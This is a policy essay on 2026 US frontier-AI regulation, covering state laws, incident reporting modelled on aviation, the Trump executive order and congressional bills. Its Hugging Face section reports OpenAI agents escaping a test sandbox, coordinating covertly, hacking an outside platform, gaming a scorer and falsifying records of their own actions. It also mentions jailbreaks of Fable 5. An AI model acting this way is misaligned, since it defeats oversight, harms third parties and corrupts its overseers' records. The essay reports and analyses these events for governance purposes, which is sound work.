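OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, the Daily Herald reported. They may have done so because the law changes little for companies that already publish safety frameworks, though annual audits would be new. Another Illinois bill was much more favorable to developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), as introduced that February, would have freed a developer from liability for critical harms if it had published a safety protocol and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It would thus have protected careless developers, whom SB 1047 would have punished, as long as they published a protocol.

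### Transparency first, or companies marking their own work

In October, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, compared the three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The paper calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. If California had fixed a list of tests in 2024, it might have missed reasoning models and AI agents working in large groups. Published frameworks let legislators compare what companies do and turn the best practices into requirements later. Promises that companies could previously break without penalty also become enforceable.

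Critics can answer that a company decides what to promise and how to word it. Suppose one developer promises to stop using a model that scores above 50% on a particular weapons test, and another promises to "consider appropriate measures". Only the first can clearly violate its framework, so the law gives developers a reason to be vague. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 would not have stopped a change like Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its commitments to pause.

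The Illinois audit solves only part of this problem. The auditor checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework, and can expose a broken promise or weak internal controls. But the law doesn't require the auditor to assess whether the framework would keep risk acceptably low, so a company with a vague framework could receive a clean report.

SB 1047 guarded against vague safety protocols in two ways. It required a protocol to be specific enough for others to check, and it let a court compare the protocol with those of rival developers. Only the comparison depended on the duty of care, and it was uncertain how a judge would apply that duty years later. California could have required checkable commitments without telling companies which ones to make, so the argument that nobody yet knows the right standard does not justify dropping the specificity requirement.

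Others think even these laws do too much. Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, complain that a few states are imposing costly rules on the whole country. The complaint about cost is hard to sustain against SB 53, which exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most duties and requires the rest to produce documents that many already produced. The complaint about national reach is stronger. Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and Dougherty reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. Although the federal government has tried to override such laws, *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks and lists similar bills in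 Michigan and Massachusetts.

### The first year of SB 53

There is little public evidence about compliance, partly because the state's public reporting under SB 53 does not begin until 1 January 2027. From then, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised figures on incidents, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. Until then, outsiders can see only what companies choose to put in their frameworks and transparency reports. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, and SB 53 does not expressly give the attorney general a right to see the redacted text.

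The attorney general can use general investigative powers instead. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation, and he subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026) also says that the department was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. The state sued OpenAI in November. But *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to the break-in, and Wiener called that a mistake. The case therefore provides little evidence of whether companies are following their published plans.

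California still has choices to make about how it applies the law, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that they will affect AI governance well beyond the state. By 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must advise the Legislature on whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Those criteria favour keeping a compute threshold, even as more models cross it.

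## Incident reporting, from a public database to legal deadlines

California's first public figures on AI incidents are due in January 2027. The idea behind them comes from aviation. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood its landing instructions and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and crashed, killing all 92 people on board.

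The United States responded in 1976 with a confidential reporting system. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send accounts of errors and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names, looks for patterns and warns the whole industry. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional breach of the rules usually avoids a penalty.

Aviation authorities distinguish accidents, in which people die or an aircraft suffers substantial damage, from incidents that could have ended that way. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), Sean McGregor gave the example of a cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew puts it out quickly and an accident if it burns them. McGregor cited an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970 and attributed it to decades of improvements in safety systems and training. Reports of near misses helped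 guide those improvements, but nobody can say how much of the fall is due to the reports.

Reporting works well in aviation partly because flights resemble one another. Thousands of crews fly the same types of aircraft to the same runways, so other crews can learn directly from one crew's near miss. By contrast, people use a general-purpose AI model for many different tasks, and its developer may replace it within months.

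AI also has no equivalent of NASA. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that aviation depends on keeping airlines, regulators and accident investigators separate, since otherwise companies tend to suppress reports or regulators politicise them. It also recommends separating reporting from liability. Such protection can coexist with a legal duty to report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) explains that European aviation law has both mandatory and voluntary reporting, treats reporters non-punitively and removes names.

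Removing names from incident reports would protect AI companies less than it protects flight crews. An anonymous report of a near miss could come from any of thousands of crews, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a reader could often guess which one had the problem. *Beyond Predictable Paths* therefore recommends replacing narrative with standard categories, each broad enough to contain many reports. These categories leave out the detail that lets others learn from a failure.

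### A public database and a common vocabulary

McGregor's paper described the AI Incident Database, which collects real-world cases where AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report, and editors review it before publication. The entries include security robots that drove away homeless people and a helpline chatbot that gave dieting advice to people with eating disorders. By September 2024 the database held more than 3,300 reports from 1,200 websites, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Several reports often describe the same event. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted 657 separate incidents in the database in May 2024, and 905 in AIAAIC, a rival database that also accepts controversies about AI.

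McGregor also used the public list of software vulnerabilities as a model. The list then had about 141,000 entries. Each entry has its own identifier, so companies and researchers can be sure they are discussing the same flaw.

The AI Incident Database made failures searchable, but its entries come mostly from news coverage. A near miss inside a laboratory will not appear unless the company or an employee discloses it, and reporting is voluntary and brings no reward. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) adds that AI databases lack specialist investigators like those in aviation. An entry can therefore record that a chatbot gave dangerous advice without establishing why.

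Companies had their own reasons to hesitate to report incidents. Participants in a workshop described in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) were unsure which model behaviour would count as an incident, why companies would take part, and how they could report accurately while protecting trade secrets and users' privacy. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), OpenAI told the institute that it had formal response plans for AI safety incidents, and the institute found no information about a serious-incident reporting framework at Google DeepMind.

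The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tried to settle what counts as an incident in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). The paper defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, human rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Aviation makes a similar distinction but uses the words differently, so an aviation "incident" is closer to an OECD "hazard".

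The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) followed with 29 criteria for describing an event, which governments can adapt to their own laws. Common criteria would let officials compare cases across jurisdictions. They do not require any company to report, and governments that did require reporting chose different definitions.

### What the laws require

| Rule | What the developer must report | To whom | Deadline |
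|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | National market authorities | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for infrastructure or a widespread breach |
| EU Code of Practice, models with systemic risk | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
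| California, SB 53 | Stolen or altered weights, or loss of control, if someone dies or is hurt; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception by a model | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if people are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | A definition that follows California's | The state, where a new office will oversee the law | 72 hours |

The deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident or, in New York, determines that one has occurred. Illinois also followed California's model, as Ziosi notes, but neither its law nor New York's applied in 2026. The EU's reporting duty for most high-risk systems will have little effect until December 2027, when the postponed rules for those systems begin to apply.

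Most of these definitions require actual harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that late amendments restricted some categories of incident to events that "actually result in harm". Only the deception clause can apply without it. That clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, except in evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour.

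If thieves copied the weights of a company's best model, the EU's Code would give the company five days to report the theft. In California, the company would not have to report it until someone died or was injured, even though a warning would be meant to prevent such harm.

The vetoed SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of any event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The bill's examples included a model acting without a user's request and a critical failure of a developer's controls. Companies would have had to judge how much an event had raised the risk. The law California later enacted is easier to apply because a death is easier to recognise than an increase in risk, but it leaves out most of the near misses that make aviation reporting useful.

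The public sees little of the incident reports filed under any of these rules. California exempts individual reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised annual figures. The EU's rules do not require incident reports to be published. California also lets members of the public submit reports, which may help when outsiders notice a problem first.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

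Outsiders did notice first in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability. The test ran in a sandbox, an environment meant to have no open connection to the internet. Agents got out and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, shows that the company had received several warnings:

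| Date (2026) | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs left messages for one another and gained forbidden internet access | An OpenAI team saw some of this around 26 May |
| 27 June | A security tool detected unusual activity from a hacking test | On-call staff, who advised that OpenAI need not stop the test |
| 5 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service, and shut it down | Incident responders; their leaders missed the importance of the messages |
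| 7 July | OpenAI resumed cyber tests | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face detected an intruder |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the breach | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked the breach to its agents and told Hugging Face | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its models' role | The public |

OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals. Its staff had treated the 5 July problem as a security fault to repair. They removed shared credentials, blocked some routes and told the software's maker about the flaw, then restarted the tests two days later. Within about a day, agents had found another way to communicate and reach the internet.

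OpenAI invited two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they looked for a way to earn a passing score anyway. Some recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but still took part.

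The two accounts differ on the motive. OpenAI describes agents trying to find solutions online, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. METR found that the agents already had a way to produce the required answers but wrongly expected the scorer to check how they got them too. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that can already produce them.

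The investigation also had limits that an air-crash investigator would not accept. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and focused on one week of activity. They did not cover OpenAI's earlier security failures, its own investigation or its planned remedies, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report noted. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called for investigators to have the kind of access that the US air-safety investigator has, required by law if companies would not grant it. The comment is persuasive about the questions METR could not ask, particularly why OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July.

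Hugging Face's disclosure was still useful to other companies. The company had tried to fight the attack with Anthropic's models, but their safety rules made them refuse much of the work, Fortune (2026) reported. Its staff switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Knowing this, other security teams can arrange suitable tools before they need them.

### Whether anyone had to report it

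California did not require a report of the break-in. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below the law's $1 billion threshold.

The official reading of the law is reasonable, but the text of the deception clause does not compel it. The clause excludes tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's test measured hacking, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the law as excluding this kind of evaluation. Sixteen days after the hearing, METR reported that agents had worked on falsifying the records of their own actions and had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A lawyer could argue that this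 was deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring. But the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, and the state would have to show that their conduct materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incident in Europe. OpenAI had signed the Code, which lists cyberattacks among the incidents to report within five days. If that period began on 20 July, it ended on 25 July. But the AI Act does not generally apply to research and testing before a model's release, and an internal model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, played a smaller part. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but did not say which duty, if any, it was fulfilling.

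Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. He is probably right, since agents had acted without anyone asking them to and OpenAI's controls had failed. The bill's shorter, 72-hour deadline might also have mattered. If it had started when OpenAI found the compromised service on 5 July, the company's report would have been due on 8 July, three days before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. A five-day limit would have expired on 10 July, and California's 15-day limit on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

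An early report would have helped only if someone had read it quickly and known what to ask. The state could not have foreseen the choice of target, but an official might have asked why OpenAI was restarting the tests after two days. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI later asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards".

Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents, as in the July case, had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local reports that SB 53 covered none of these events. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies. Companies that have announced no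 incidents may have had none, failed to notice them or chosen not to disclose them.

### California's suit

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court under its general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Attorney General Rob Bonta's main allegations are that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes the claim that the attack was therefore "entirely foreseeable".

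The complaint also alleges that OpenAI officials told the state the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to provide detailed information about all of the incidents. The state says OpenAI responded to subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of messages. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI answered that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified affected organisations. It said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

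OpenAI's reply is somewhat persuasive, given what other companies have disclosed. But it does not address the complaint about withheld details, and those details would be the main evidence of how common the problem is.

Bonta wants a court order against the practices, repayment of money people and organisations lost, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000. METR estimated that it used about twice that much in free computing credits to investigate one incident. The court could count violations differently, and an order that changed how OpenAI runs its tests would matter more than the penalties.

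### Objections to relying on reports

Companies might not report incidents that would embarrass them, even when the law requires it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. A duty to report still makes silence risky, because an employee or a victim may reveal the incident later. This deterrent is weak in California because companies can legally conceal most near misses and the whistleblower rules protect only some employees.

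Reporting can also expose a company to lawsuits. Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, state attorneys general (2026) wrote that facts "already in the public record" suggested possible violations of consumer and privacy law, and asked the company to preserve its documents. California said its figure of more than 80 incidents came from OpenAI. Other companies may decide to investigate less or write less down. METR stood by its conclusions, but said the risk of discouraging future cooperation had influenced its judgements while drafting and negotiating redactions.

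Aviation rules protect people who report honest mistakes, and AI law could copy part of this approach. But NASA's reporting system mainly shields individual pilots, and it does not cover crimes or accidents. Giving complete immunity to a company that knowingly restarts a dangerous test would reduce its incentive to be careful. A narrower rule could bar the state from using a promptly filed report as evidence but still let it sue over facts it establishes by other means. Employees who report their own errors could get stronger protection.

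Authorities also need people to read the reports. METR's team had about 1,300 long transcripts from one week and relied heavily on AI to analyse them. One AI analysis failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive, and a second suggested that the first had exaggerated the problem. An emergency office that received 80 such files would need technical staff, access to the underlying records and a way to pick out the urgent cases. According to Ziosi, California still has to decide how to sort incident information. METR proposes that companies log all incidents systematically and that independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's work. That would use scarce investigators better than fully investigating every report.

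Even perfect reporting might give no warning of the worst events. Suppose that none of 80 loss-of-control incidents injured anyone, and that each had the same chance p of doing so. The largest value of p that fits this record at the usual 95% confidence level is:

(1 − p)^80 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3.7%

It would take about three million incidents, all harmless, to show that the chance of a harmful one was below one in a million. Airlines can gather evidence on that scale because they make tens of millions of flights a year, but AI developers cannot. AI incidents also differ so much that a record of agents cheating on tests is almost no help in predicting whether a terrorist will use a model to make a pathogen.

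Loss of control may give more warning than deliberate misuse. The agents' attack on Hugging Face was part of a series of events that had begun two months earlier, and OpenAI's staff had seen parts of it at least three times. But a person who uses a model to plan an attack has good reason to make the conversations look ordinary, so the first clear incident could be the attack itself.

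## Washington in 2026, with secret benchmarks, voluntary audits and licensing bills

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but withheld it from the public because it considered the model too great a threat to cybersecurity. Trump had revoked Biden's reporting order 15 months earlier, and his administration had promised not to interfere with the industry. Mythos gave the administration a reason to examine models before release. Trump called off a planned signing of an executive order in May, then signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) traces the order to Anthropic's announcement.

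The abandoned draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order allows up to 30. It also gives the Secretary of Commerce a consulting role, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

### Coverage by classified test

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), required several agencies to develop classified tests of models' advanced cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects military networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials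 access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners.

The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which may come well before any public release. Thirty days is also the maximum, so a company could offer two days and stay within the order's terms.

The definition contains no compute threshold, so it could cover an efficient model that fell below both 10^25 and 10^26 operations if the model was good enough at hacking. But under any definition based on capability, a developer cannot know in advance whether a model will qualify, and the order relies on developers to come forward. Companies also see the assessments only when officials choose to share them, which adds to the uncertainty. Some secrecy may be justified, because a developer could train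 a model to score just below a published threshold.

Biden's order had also named biological weapons and the evasion of human control. Under Trump's, a model that could help someone make a pathogen is not covered unless it is also good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift in focus from AI safety to security, and warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or the review is too short. The new order does go further in letting officials receive the model itself, rather than the written answers they got under Biden's.

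The order names no statute that would let the government compel anyone, and it disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that Trump could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without a statute, and that courts would quickly have stopped an attempt. The law firm Ropes & Gray's client guide, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls the order "voluntary in form" but notes that it was the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release.

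### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used a compulsory power. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which had sent out Biden's questionnaire and enforces the chip controls, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from the publicly available Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. According to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

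The bureau acted after reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform cyber tasks it was supposed to refuse. Anthropic replied that models already on the market could do the same, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made that point in an open letter. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the administration had first spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. The government disclosed no specific threat, so outsiders cannot tell who was right. If Anthropic was right, shutting off one model did little to protect anyone. Tests comparing Fable 5 with its competitors could have settled the question, but the agencies had until August to develop the tests in Trump's order.

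Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19 days. In return for having the controls lifted, it had agreed to look actively for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations.

While Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it gave access only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The risk analysis firm RANE reported in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that OpenAI objected to making such a process the "long-term default". RANE warned that such restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. A 12-day delay is weak evidence for that, though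 a review lasting months could well have that effect.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. The White House said they had met the deadline, but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Officials discussed the framework with leading AI companies on 4 August, and most of what the public knows comes from people familiar with those discussions.

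Sources told The Wall Street Journal that the framework asks for pre-release testing only of closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities (*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, Ramkumar, 2026). American models that anyone can download are exempt. The sources expected the framework to affect Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but perhaps not Meta or Elon Musk's SpaceX. They also thought that companies and officials might disagree about what "state-of-the-art" meant. The order lets the NSA's director settle such a disagreement, but a company that thinks its model isn't state-of-the-art may never ask for a decision.

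*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. It is hard to justify on security grounds, because nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. The exemption may matter little for now, since the best downloadable models are still some months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability. But abilities that triggered a review this year could appear next year in downloadable models released without one.

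By September, a coalition from the left and the right was asking the White House to publish the framework. Open-source developers had largely been unable to preview it, so Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favoured the big companies. The exemption reduces that advantage over American open models, but a new company building a closed model would still have to guess at rules that its largest competitors had discussed with the White House.

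The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before the model's release in November, so the framework apparently did not prevent all such sharing.

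### A licence in practice

Conner, of the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, argued in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the arrangement amounts to "de facto" licensing. The administration decides what standard a powerful model must meet, who can use it early and when the public can have it. No law requires companies to take part, but OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, which Conner regards as an implicit threat to every later developer.

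Some on the right agreed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said on 26 June that events had proved its author's early-June prediction that the order would create a "de facto involuntary" approval system. Executives also told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if someone later found a safety problem.

This evidence shows that companies are under pressure to cooperate, but not that a licensing system is working. The Fable 5 shutdown relied on export controls, not the June order, and both the shutdown and the GPT-5.6 delay came before the framework was finished. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules, which fits the two cases better than licensing does. Such a policy is in some ways worse for a company than licensing. A licence applicant can normally read the requirements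 and appeal a refusal, while Anthropic had to negotiate in private.

Conner conceded that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He was more worried about how a president could abuse this power. Officials could secretly make the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic one, a trusted partner before an election, or delay a model while a competitor with ties to the president's family released its own. The government was also in court over the Pentagon's decision in March to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so suspicion of retaliation was reasonable even without proof. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, published a similar warning that an administration with power over releases could extract concessions from developers and restrict speech.

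The Atlantic Council article proposed instead that CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, evaluate them under public criteria. The Bureau of Industry and Security could restrict a model only after CAISI had made a written finding. Congress would receive the government's finding of broad, ongoing harm within 48 hours, and emergency orders would expire after 30 days unless the government produced new evidence. In Anthropic's case, the written finding would have mattered more than the 30-day limit, because the company could have contested the finding, while its suspension lasted only 19 days.

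### The September accord and its auditors

In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the White House commitments of 2023, did not sign. The accord contained four commitments but no dates. In December, the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, which is called the Super Intelligence Force and chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

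Each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

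A company can therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Illinois's audit requirement is stricter but does not apply until 2028, and the accord could bring auditors into the companies a year earlier. Its value will depend on what the auditors may examine and whether anyone outside the company sees the results.

### How Congress moved away from overriding the states

Congress had been trying for more than a year to decide whether federal law should preempt, or replace, state rules on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, then spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that overrode state laws. The Institute for Law & AI reports that he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that Mythos's cyber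 abilities had motivated her.

Their 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, appeared two days after Trump signed his order. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Opposition came from both parties, including from Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, who called preemption a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

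OpenAI supported the general idea and in a June blueprint proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then stop states from making their own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says the blueprint also called for a stronger CAISI to evaluate frontier models. Companies would gain a single set of rules, but states could no longer fix weaknesses in the laws Congress had copied.

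In July, Obernolte and Trahan replaced their draft with the FRONTIER Act, which barred new state obligations only on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws, regulate uses of AI and protect children. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing, praised the narrower preemption of state law in a statement collected by Capitol Releases. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

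Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft in September would have overridden state AI laws, but also imposed a duty of care on developers and let the government block unsafe models. California had dropped a duty of care after Newsom's veto in 2024.

By early December, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI before it, and none would override stronger state laws. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Shakeel Hashim called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Democrats had won control of Congress in November and were due to take over in January.

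### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The July text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model by the same threshold as California, more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning. Every developer above it would have to publish reports on its models and report critical safety incidents. Further duties depend on a developer's finances over the previous three years:

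| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; annual compliance audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed private verifier |

The spending test would cover some companies that California's revenue test misses. A developer that had spent $3 billion and earned $100 million would count as large under this bill but be exempt from most of SB 53. A developer with almost no revenue would still be exempt from the added duties, however much it spent.

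Under the proposal as written, a new official in the Commerce Department could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. When reviewing it, the official would have to consider progress in algorithms, which is a reason to lower it. The official could conclude that dangerous models fell below 10^26 operations and have no power to cover them.

The July bill has stronger incident reporting rules than California's law. A developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face in the same week that the sponsors introduced the bill. Under the bill, that break-in would probably have had to be reported if the models were above the compute threshold.

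The verifiers would judge whether a company's safeguards were "adequate to ensure that the anticipated benefits" of a model outweighed its catastrophic risk. The test depends on both the probability and the size of each. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $100 billion, and the worst accident it might cause would do $10 trillion of damage. On a simple reading, the largest acceptable chance of that accident is:

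$100 billion / $10 trillion = 1%

If the expected benefits doubled, the acceptable chance would rise to 2%, but aviation regulators set a maximum failure rate that stays the same however profitable an aircraft is. Nobody can estimate the benefits or the chance for a frontier model with much confidence. The company and its customers would also receive many of the benefits, while the public bore much of the risk.

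King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, defended the use of verifiers because they could update their methods as models changed, while technical standards written into law would go out of date. The danger is that a company will choose a lenient verifier. The bill tries to prevent this by requiring verifiers to be independent of the industry. A verifier would also lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give verifiers a reason to be strict, though the penalty might come only after a serious failure.

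The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. Federal officials could not restrict a frontier model on these grounds in any other way, which would have made the Fable 5 shutdown harder. Commerce might still have argued that it was controlling an export, not responding to an imminent catastrophe.

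*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, criticised the bill for doing so little to set up its own regulator. Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, without Obernolte's formal support. Hashim described it as the least prescriptive of the three December bills, with no binding federal safety standards.

### Licences, government testers and limits on pace

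Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, much as Altman had proposed to the Senate in 2023. Hashim thought the bill would in effect write the administration's current practice into law. In September, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that the law should require every company to have them.

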